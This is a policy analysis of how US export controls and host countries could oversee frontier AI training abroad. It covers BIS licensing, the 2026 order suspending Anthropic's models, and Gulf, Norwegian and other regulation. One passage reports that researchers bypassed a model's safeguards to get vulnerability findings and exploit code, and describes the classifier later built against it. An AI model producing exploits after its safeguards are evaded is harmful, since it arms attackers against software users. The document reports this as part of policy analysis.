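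A license could also apply to people the safety laws don't cover, such as the Emirati technicians who run the machines. BIS could require their employer to keep records, admit inspectors and report break-ins. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Institute for Progress, told Transformer that conditional access to chips could support a "chips-for-peace-style, multilateral governance regime for AI".

The legal basis for overseeing data centers abroad through export licenses is weaker than the leverage the licenses provide. The 2018 act allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, including to keep goods from being used in weapons of mass destruction programs or deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure. In the November rule, BIS justified its restrictions partly on the grounds that advanced models could help develop such weapons. A duty to test models for those abilities would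 fit that reasoning fairly well, but a general duty to make models reliable or honest would fit it badly.

The San Francisco firm would also object that BIS was using an export law to regulate AI development, since the firm could train the same model in California without any federal safety duty. BIS could answer that a foreign site carries extra risks. That answer is convincing for theft of the model's weights, which American authorities have less power to prevent or investigate abroad, but much less convincing for the model's own behavior, which is the same wherever the chips are.

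Even so, the firm might never sue, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, and a company waiting for chips has good reason not to antagonize the office that approves them. Without a lawsuit, BIS could impose duties that Congress never clearly authorized. Congress has also been working on clearer powers over rented computing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, months before BIS issued its own rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about earlier data center arrangements contestable.

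Conditions that depend on one administration can also disappear with the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, before anyone had to comply. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so that rule was not entirely the agency's own work. An administration that wanted more Gulf investment could drop a safety condition from the next license without announcing it.

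The secrecy of export licenses makes this worse, because the public would have to trust the government that a license contained a safety duty at all. State law involves some secrecy too, since California keeps companies' summaries of internal risks confidential, but anyone can read SB 53 and see what it requires of companies.

Buyers who dislike the conditions might switch to other chips. The San Francisco firm has little chance of switching, because it would have to adapt its software, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere could violate US export rules. A Gulf company has more freedom to switch, and Transformer reported the concern that blocking exports might push Arab countries toward China. A modest reporting duty seems unlikely to do that, given that G42 has already accepted limits on its Chinese ties to get Nvidia's chips.

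The firm could avoid a safety condition more easily by choosing another country. It needs no license to send chips to its own cluster in Norway, and in Malaysia it can rely on the exemption for American companies. If BIS put strict safety conditions only in licenses for the Gulf, some developers might build in countries like Norway or Malaysia instead. To prevent that, BIS would have to bring back licensing for most of the world. The chip industry fought that requirement in 2025, and the administration formally abandoned it in November.

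## Does training abroad take the model itself out of US export control?

US export rules can apply to a model as well as to the chips that trained it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. A San Francisco firm that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would have one more argument against such an order, because weights produced there may not count as American. But its code, its staff in California and any copy of the weights it brought home would still fall under US export rules.

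### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

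On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic in an is-informed letter not to give foreign nationals either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that, as with chips, the requirement covered transfers abroad as well as exports from the United States. It also covered releasing the models to foreign persons on American soil, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

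Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

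Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models and their safeguards earlier. The export order thus led to safety measures that no federal statute required.

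### The powers the letter cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

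The military intelligence provision is a weak basis for a worldwide order. The letter mentioned a fear that military intelligence users might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Norwegian engineer. The government could argue that an adversary can borrow a Canadian's account, though that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product with military uses.

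In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the act as the interim-control provision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters follow a different process from license applications. That may answer the question for the military intelligence provision, but it doesn't show that the department could skip the process for an interim control.

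BIS had used is-informed letters before, mostly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this exchange is an export. When the user is a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat it as an export only if technology or source code is "released" to that person. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. As with rented computing, BIS had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if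 the customer received no technology or source code.

The government's best answer is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's replies to a massive number of questions. With enough replies, the new model can gain some of the original's abilities. *Harvard Law Review* responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The distillation argument is also much weaker against a customer who asks for help with a contract than against one who sends millions of systematic queries.

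Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a reply could itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That might cover a working exploit, but not most chatbot replies. The letter also named the two models without identifying any kind of reply or any controlled item that replies would help build.

Congress has acted as if BIS lacked clear power over remote use. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide that power. When introducing the Senate version, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said that the existing statute does not explicitly address remote access. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill counts against the government's reading, though legislators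 sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing does not settle the question, because it requires licenses for chips and not for the use of a model.

Legion, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the matter.

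### When US export rules cover a foreign-made model

An order like the one to Anthropic can cover only items that are "subject to" the export regulations. Software or technology can meet that test in four ways:

- It is in the United States, regardless of who made it.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25% by value and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries.
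- It is foreign-made but is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant built with them.

An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a license. Material that a company publishes for everyone is generally not subject to them at all. According to *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic might have used that exception. The exception fits weights that anyone can download much better than a service whose weights are secret, though.

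The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have settled the status of most frontier models trained abroad. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it added a control on closed (unpublished) weights trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also had a direct-product rule, under which weights from a plant outside the United States could be subject to US rules if they met tests for how they were produced and where they were going (Bureau of Industry and Security, *AI Diffusion Rule*). A data center full of Nvidia chips would have been the plant. The San Francisco firm's weights could therefore have come under US rules because of the chips, even if none of the project's engineers were American.

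That control never took practical effect, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the Diffusion Rule before rescinding it. Direct-product rules remain for certain goods and buyers, such as Huawei, but none is written for model weights. To control most models trained abroad, the government now has to rely on their American origin or American content.

### Sending code and staff to Abu Dhabi

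Before the run, the San Francisco firm has to get its training code to the cluster. Code written in California is of US origin, so it stays subject to the regulations after it arrives. The regulations also cover know-how. If an American engineer flies to Abu Dhabi and explains a training method to Emirati technicians, the conversation can be an export even if the engineer shares no files.

Under the current rules, the firm would probably not need a license for ordinary training code, but it would need one for the chips. BIS could require a license for the code too by sending the firm an is-informed letter, and a letter sent at this point could stop the run before it started.

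Encryption would help the firm only a little. Storing properly encrypted files in most foreign countries, including the UAE, does not count as an export under the regulations, but the chips in an ordinary training run work on decrypted code and weights. The firm could further reduce its exposure by having the operator's staff maintain the machines without access to either.

### Holding the finished weights there

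When the training run ends, the model's weights are stored in Abu Dhabi and have never been in the United States. The regulations have no test of origin designed for such files. The government would argue that the weights are American because researchers in San Francisco designed the model, wrote the code and directed the run. The firm would answer that the weights are Emirati because they were created in the Emirates, just as a car built there would be Emirati even if Americans had designed it.

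The government has the better case if the researchers stayed in California, since the Emirati side supplied little except machines and power. Its case would be much weaker if a subsidiary had developed the model with its own staff and methods. The 25% rule would not help the government much, because it counts only American content that would itself need a license for the destination. Ordinary code probably needs no license for the UAE, so it would not count.

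BIS can also require American citizens and companies to get a license before they support military intelligence users in certain countries, even if the products involved are foreign. In October 2022 it used a related power over Americans' activities to restrict their work for advanced chip factories in China. BIS could tell the firm's American staff not to help a Chinese military customer use the Abu Dhabi model, but it could not use this power to ban every foreign user.

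If the weights are subject to the regulations, an order would disrupt the foreign cluster more than a domestic one. The firm could leave the weights where they were, but it might need a license to move them to another Emirati company's data center or to let a local engineer work with them. To apply the order to customers in Berlin using the model hosted in Abu Dhabi, the government would have to show both that the weights were American and that answering a prompt transferred them.

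### Bringing the weights home

The firm needs no US export license to copy the weights from Abu Dhabi to San Francisco. But once the copy is in the United States, it is subject to the regulations. Sending it abroad again is an export, and giving the files to a researcher in San Francisco who holds only a work visa may count as one.

The original in Abu Dhabi would not become American just because a copy existed in California. But if researchers in California trained the copy further and sent the new version back, they would be exporting it, and the firm could hardly call that version foreign. To keep arguing that its models are of foreign origin, the firm would have to do the later development abroad too.

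### Would such orders keep models at home or push them out?

The inference that companies will keep their best models in the United States rests mostly on the wording of the June order. A firm that expects such an order would not want its weights in a country where moving them or sharing them with local staff might require a license. But being based at home did not protect Anthropic, whose American customers lost access along with everyone else, and no developer is publicly known to have brought weights home because of the order. Companies visibly responded by cooperating. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 another developer limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

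Companies might instead develop models where US orders don't apply. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* predicts that broad restrictions may lead to "jurisdictional arbitrage", but it doesn't document a company moving. Rozenshtein raises a more specific concern, that a control on weights would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents and make it much harder for American companies to recruit foreign researchers. If those researchers went to work abroad, a foreign developer could build models with less American know-how.

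The San Francisco firm would gain little by moving only its cluster abroad, since Lutnick could still send the next letter to its chief executive. To avoid such orders, it would need a foreign company, foreign staff and independently developed code, and it would still depend on American chips. The partners announced the planned Abu Dhabi campus more than a year before the order, so the campus is not evidence of an attempt to escape it. The order also lasted only 18 days, which is a weak reason to move a project that takes years to build.

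Repeated orders would give companies more reason to react, in either direction. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process. How often BIS uses those tools may depend on a choice described in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Orders should stay rare if officials restrict only models that give an adversary something it cannot already get elsewhere, but nearly every frontier model could be restricted if any sensitive ability is enough.

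## Could host countries oversee frontier training themselves?

A government can regulate any data center in its territory and, as a last resort, shut it down. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that the more computing a country has abroad, the less say it has over whether that computing is used responsibly. Some of that influence passes to the host country, if the host is equipped to use it. But none of six countries that have or want large AI clusters appears to require developers to test a frontier model during training or to report that training has begun.

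### What a host would need

Suppose the San Francisco firm has started a run in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government wants to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would need five things:

- A legal duty on someone in the country. The duty could fall on the developer, the data center's operator or the company that rents out the chips. Without one, officials can ask questions but nobody has to answer.
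- A power to demand information or enter the site, so that officials can check the answers.
- Staff who can evaluate models. Testing for weapons knowledge takes machine learning engineers and biologists, and few telecoms or data protection regulators employ them.
- Access to the developer's systems. The operator can unlock the building and hand over electricity records, but the firm's researchers in California control the code, the logs and the model.
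- Willingness to use the power against an investor. A government that spent years attracting a multibillion-dollar project may hesitate to interrupt it.

Most countries already check a data center's power supply, water use, security and handling of personal data, which officials can do without knowing what the chips are computing. These checks can be strict. In 2024 the Malaysian state of Johor, a hub of the country's data center boom, rejected almost 30% of applications because of concerns about water and power. But an operator could pass all these checks while its customer trained a dangerous model.

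The table applies the five tests to oversight of the model. The powers in the third column mostly concern the building.

| Host | Duty concerning the model | Power to demand information or enter | Staff to evaluate frontier models | Access to the developer's systems | Willingness to act against an investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None for private developers | Over data and cybersecurity, with gaps | A test lab, aimed at AI in use | By agreement | Doubtful, because of state-linked investments |
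| Saudi Arabia | None, only guidance | Over cloud services, cybersecurity and personal data | No dedicated team known | By agreement | Doubtful, because of state-linked investments |
| Norway | None yet | Over data center security | No dedicated team known | By agreement | Likely, but untested |
| United Kingdom | None at the end of 2025 | Over personal data and network security | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement, and in regular use | Untested |
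| Malaysia | None at the end of 2025 | Over cybersecurity, personal data and chip exports | A small policy office | By agreement | Shown over water and power, untested over models |
| India | Only incident reports and customer records | Broad, especially for national security | A young network of research bodies | By agreement, or by order in security cases | Untested |

### Rules for the building, guidance for the model

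The UAE has no dedicated AI law in force, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. A decree-law announced on December 8 covers federal bodies' use of AI (Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026)), so it would not bind a private developer.

Even the UAE's rules on personal data are incomplete. The country passed a data protection law in 2021, but by June 2026 the government had neither issued the regulations needed to apply it nor clearly named an authority to enforce it against companies, as Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) explains. The new federal authority, which reports to the cabinet and can propose laws and set standards, may fill these gaps, though the compliance work it has announced concerns federal bodies.

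Financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own data protection commissioners, who impose penalties. If the San Francisco firm put a subsidiary in the Abu Dhabi zone, its commissioner could investigate which personal data was used to train the model, but not what the model could do.

Saudi Arabia relies on guidance as well. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists no AI statute and no formal plan for one. The national framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, although the consultancy DGA Group expects binding rules to follow (*Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, 2026). The kingdom's cybersecurity and cloud regulators do carry out compliance checks, so they could probably inspect how a data center protects model weights.

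India's rules come closest to covering the training itself. Since 2022, its cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, has required data centers to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Data centers and cloud companies must also record who rents their servers and for what purpose, and keep those records for at least five years. An Indian official could therefore find out that the San Francisco firm had rented a cluster for training, which the disclosures under US state laws would not show. But the government concluded in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines that India did not need a separate AI law for now, so Indian law does not require anyone to test the model.

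The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Malaysia had no AI statute by then either, though its digital ministry was preparing one. Both countries do have powers over data centers and their contents. Britain's data protection regulator can get a warrant to search premises, and since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips.

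### Norway and the European Economic Area

Norway expects to adopt the EU's AI Act, even though it is not an EU member. It belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU law binds these countries only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement, and Norway then has to put it into national law.

Neither step is complete. The government published a draft law for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. It missed that date and now hopes to send a bill to parliament in spring 2027. That timing also depends on the EEA negotiations, according to the law firm BAHR's *The EU AI Act*. On October 30 the government opened another consultation, on the amendments the EU made in July (Teige, 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*).

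The Act's model duties apply to models sold in the European market, wherever they were trained, so the delay matters less for training than it seems. Once Norway joins the system, offering a model to Norwegians should count as a sale in that market.

Norwegian officials would also have only a small part in enforcing those duties. The government chose Nkom, the communications authority, to coordinate AI supervision (Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*). The choice followed DFØ's *Governance structure for the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), in which the state's public management agency advised against creating a new body. But inside the EU, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI products. Under the EEA Agreement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority often takes the Commission's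 role toward Norwegian companies. Whether it would do so for AI models depends on the terms on which Norway adopts the Act.

Nkom does regulate data centers, whose operators have had to register with it and meet security requirements since January 2025. Nkom's *Internet in Norway 2026* (2026) confirms that the AI Act is not yet Norwegian law and notes that the Act's rules on models may affect Norwegian businesses that use powerful models.

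Norway may adopt its own measures sooner. Urke reported in October that the government was working on an AI safety strategy (*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, 2026). In November the government appointed an expert group to assess quickly what AI means for the country's basic security interests, according to the digitalization ministry's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). Until such work produces a rule, the San Francisco firm could face fewer conditions in Norway than in Abu Dhabi, because it would not need a US chip license in Norway.

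### Who could test the model

The United Kingdom is the only one of the six known to have a large government team for testing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has reported a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, far more than the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had in August. The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a company can refuse access or grant it too late for the results to change anything.

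Other published budgets are far smaller. India approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) for its national AI program in 2024, including about ₹20 crore, or 0.2%, for "safe and trusted AI". In January 2025 it announced a safety institute, a network of universities and other research bodies. Malaysia set aside RM10 million (a little over $2 million) in its 2025 budget for a National AI Office, which both promotes AI and prepares rules for it. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Norway do not appear to have published a separate budget for testing frontier models.

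The UAE has at least begun to build a testing service. Its Cyber Security Council governs a national laboratory that tests and certifies AI models and agents for security and safety, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. The laboratory serves government bodies, infrastructure operators and companies that deploy AI. Its certificates could help a ministry choose a chatbot, but certifying a finished product comes too late to affect how it was trained.

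Saudi Arabia has a UNESCO-sponsored center for AI research and ethics in Riyadh, and the cabinet approved its statute in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research*, 2026). A research center could train evaluators, but it would need legal powers to inspect a developer.

Hosting a training cluster gives a government bargaining power over the developer, but adds little to the government's ability to test a model, since testers can work remotely. The host could halt a run until the developer admitted outside testers, and could borrow them from Britain or hire a private evaluator. Brookings warns that hosts could gain leverage over the United States because clusters are so costly to relocate. A host could also use that leverage to promote safety.

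### Data embassies and the Global AI Hub Law

A host could also leave oversight to another country by agreeing that foreign law governs certain data or systems on its soil. Estonia pioneered this arrangement, called a data embassy, after cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it depended on its digital services. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps backups of critical government data in Luxembourg, which guarantees not to interfere with them.

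The Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, does not cover these sites, so the two governments had to write their own terms, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain instead passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign law apply to approved cloud centers.

Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. According to *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a guide by the law firm Clyde & Co, the draft would allow three types of hub.

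| Hub | Who uses it | Which law governs the hosted data and services | Agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | That government's own | Required |
| Extended | An approved operator and its customers | The partner country's | Required |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi provider | That of an approved country where the customer has its home or is incorporated | Not required |

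The draft was still not law in August 2026, when *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) described Saudi Arabia and Bahrain as countries that sell sovereignty as a service. CMS notes that the draft does not regulate AI models, despite its title.

An extended hub might suit the San Francisco firm, but a private hub would not, since it serves only a foreign government. EnterpriseAM reports that the operator of an extended hub would run the site under Saudi law, while the partner country would oversee compliance with its own law for the hosted data. US authority over the model would therefore depend on the agreement. The partner government would also have to guarantee the operator's compliance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the United States would have a reason to check what the operator was doing.

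In a virtual hub, American courts could order the production of a customer's data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders unless the kingdom's vital interests were at stake (O'Connell, in *KSA*). This would help American investigators, who may otherwise have to ask a foreign court for the operator's records and wait. The customer's home authorities would also have the power to oversee the hosted content, investigate it and take enforcement action over it (Mondaq, *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*).

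But the draft can only allow American law to apply, not add to it, and no general federal law requires developers to test their models. A Saudi statute cannot extend an American one that Congress meant to apply only within the United States. It is also unclear whether the rules for a customer's "content" would cover the training itself. Weights stored in the hub would probably count as content, but a developer's decision to continue a risky run is an action, so it might not.

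The virtual hub could even create a new form of arbitrage. If the applicable law depends on where the customer is incorporated, a developer could rent the hub through a subsidiary in an approved country with no frontier AI law. Saudi Arabia could refuse to approve such a country, but it would lose business.

Ending an arrangement would also take time. Mondaq reports that privileges for virtual hubs would continue for a transition period after termination, for example 120 days. A 100-day training run could start and finish within that period.

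The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) warns that incomplete laws can leave loopholes in such schemes and that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections". It recommends independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, and regular reviews of monitoring data, for example by a joint commission. An agreement with Saudi Arabia could go further by authorizing a specific US agency to enter the hub and stop a training run. The United States would then have more control than it has over an ordinary foreign data center. If the agreement lacked these terms, Saudi Arabia could give up some of its authority without any US agency taking it on.

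Other potential hosts are interested in data embassies. Nighat writes that India has explored them with the UAE, and that Singapore has considered one in the Indian state of Gujarat. Malaysia's digital minister discussed the idea at Davos in January, citing the limited water and energy available for data centers (Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026)). These governments want investment and secure access to computing, so they are unlikely to add safety requirements unless a partner country asks for them.

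### When the state is also an investor

In the Gulf, the officials who would have to stop a training run may answer to people who profit from it. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the company building Stargate UAE. He also chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which CMS lists among the bodies that oversee AI.

OpenAI, the customer, is one of G42's partners in Stargate UAE, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It has received state-linked investment from MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology fund that Tahnoon also chairs. Cisco, another partner in the project, helped set up the UAE's national testing laboratory.

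Saudi Arabia has a similar overlap. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the AI company Humain (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the fund and heads the government as prime minister. The communications ministry also announced that it had signed an agreement with Humain to develop AI infrastructure and explore investment opportunities (MCIT, 2026).

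A host country that owns part of a data center can lose money by delaying training. If a $35 billion site like the one at New Carlisle lost its value evenly over five years, each idle day would cost the owner about $19 million, and a 30-day safety pause would cost nearly $600 million unless another customer could use the chips. A country that owns shares in the developer also has a reason not to publish a bad test result, since doing so could reduce the value of those shares.

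Ownership is less of a problem when it is small and separate from the regulator. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns roughly 1% of Nvidia and many other technology companies, but it invests only abroad, and the central bank manages it. Nkom has no obvious reason to protect those shares when it inspects a data center in Norway.

Defenders of the Gulf states can reply that an owner has more to lose from an accident than an ordinary regulator does. The UAE also has good reason to want reliable models because it plans to depend on AI heavily. In April 2026 its cabinet set a goal of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. Both Gulf states also need to keep the US government's trust to get more chips.

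These incentives give hosts more reason to guard against some risks than others. A host that needs chips has reason to prevent smuggling and limit Chinese involvement, because those are the known conditions of supply. EnterpriseAM reports that Saudi access depends on avoiding Chinese AI technology. An owner will also guard against fires, break-ins and failures in its own government's services. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help attackers in another country, because most of the damage would fall on others.

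The UAE's nuclear program is better evidence that a state can regulate its own investment. The government created a separate nuclear regulator in 2009, and its first director general was a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The first reactor at the state-owned Barakah plant was due to start in 2017, but the regulator did not license it until February 2020, after the operator had taken more time to prepare its staff. The Emirati government accepted an expensive delay to a prestige project. But its regulator could rely on decades of international safety standards and on reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI regulator in Abu Dhabi would have to decide what counts as a safe model with far less outside help.

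## What decides where AI firms build their training clusters?

AI firms build their largest clusters where they can get a lot of electricity soon, which so far has mostly been in the United States. Investment from Gulf states, local opposition to data centers and US government policy also affect the choice. Analysts who list the reasons do not mention AI safety rules, but a firm that wanted to escape such rules might well not say so.

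### Where the capacity is

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts in late November 2026. The five largest are all in the United States: xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 megawatts); New Carlisle (1,037), which Colossus 2 has overtaken; OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (824); Meta's Prometheus (676); and a Microsoft site in Atlanta (636). The largest foreign site is DayOne's in Johor, Malaysia, at 473 megawatts. It ranked fifth in the world in a slightly earlier Epoch AI list.

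The biggest sites under construction are also American. The top five by planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) total about 9.1 gigawatts, and the largest is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, so the ranking leaves out most announced projects.

The list has large gaps. In September it covered about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three of its 86 sites at that time were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

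Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, is a rougher source for regional totals. It starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI data center capacity worldwide at the beginning of 2026. The table converts its percentages into gigawatts.

| Region | Early 2026 | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the remaining 25 GW | About 255 GW |
| China | About 3.3 GW | About 56 GW |
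| Europe | About 1.5 GW | About 21 GW |
| All other countries | The rest of that 25 GW | About 41 GW |

The current Chinese figure counts chips by owner, so it may include chips that Chinese companies keep abroad. In an older estimate, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% in March 2025 and China's at about 15%.

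The forecast for "all other countries" is based on announcements. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE (5 GW), India (5), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5). These total almost 24 GW, more than all 99 of Epoch AI's sites can draw today. But the total includes the UAE's 5 GW, and the UAE campus had no capacity in operation on November 18.

Existing data center capacity has become more concentrated in America, but a growing share of proposed capacity is elsewhere. American markets hold 15 of the top 20 places, up from 13 two years earlier, in Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026), which covers the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies. In Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), which covers proposals for sites above 100 megawatts, North America's share of the proposed power fell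 from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Companies drop many proposals before building anything, so the shift away from North America may turn out smaller than it looks.

### Training and serving users

None of these figures separates training from inference, which is the work of answering users' questions. A company can use the same chips for either and run several jobs at one site. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will need more energy than training from 2027, but also cites a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear.

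The foreign share of training is probably smaller than the foreign share of capacity, because companies have reasons to put inference abroad that do not apply to training. Users get faster responses from a nearby data center. Some countries' laws also require companies to process data locally, according to a comment by Ina Fried of Axios within Bragg (2026), *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*. Such laws draw data centers into the countries that pass them.

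Available estimates also suggest that developers do much of their computing in the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, triple the year before. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, by OpenAI's internal estimate. Much of Anthropic's capacity was at New Carlisle, and xAI did most of its work in Memphis. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data.

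### Power, money and chips

In 2024 the case for building abroad was mostly about electricity. Transformer cited a forecast from the Institute for Progress that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would probably grow by only 30. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, thought the United States could build only a few five-gigawatt data centers by then. He expected the Gulf states to add power plants faster because they had recent experience, ample resources and lighter permitting.

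The American shortage has been less of an obstacle than that forecast implied. Brookings notes that connecting to the grid can take years in some parts of the country, but the United States is still one of the fastest places in the world to get power for a data center. Developers there often build a power plant next to the data center instead of waiting for the grid. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

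The first Gulf cluster has not been built much faster. Builders started clearing land for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in June 2025 and finished them about 18 months later, with commissioning still to come. A similar data center in the emirate of Ajman ran more than a year late, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). Power in the UAE is also limited. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size the campus could need power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand.

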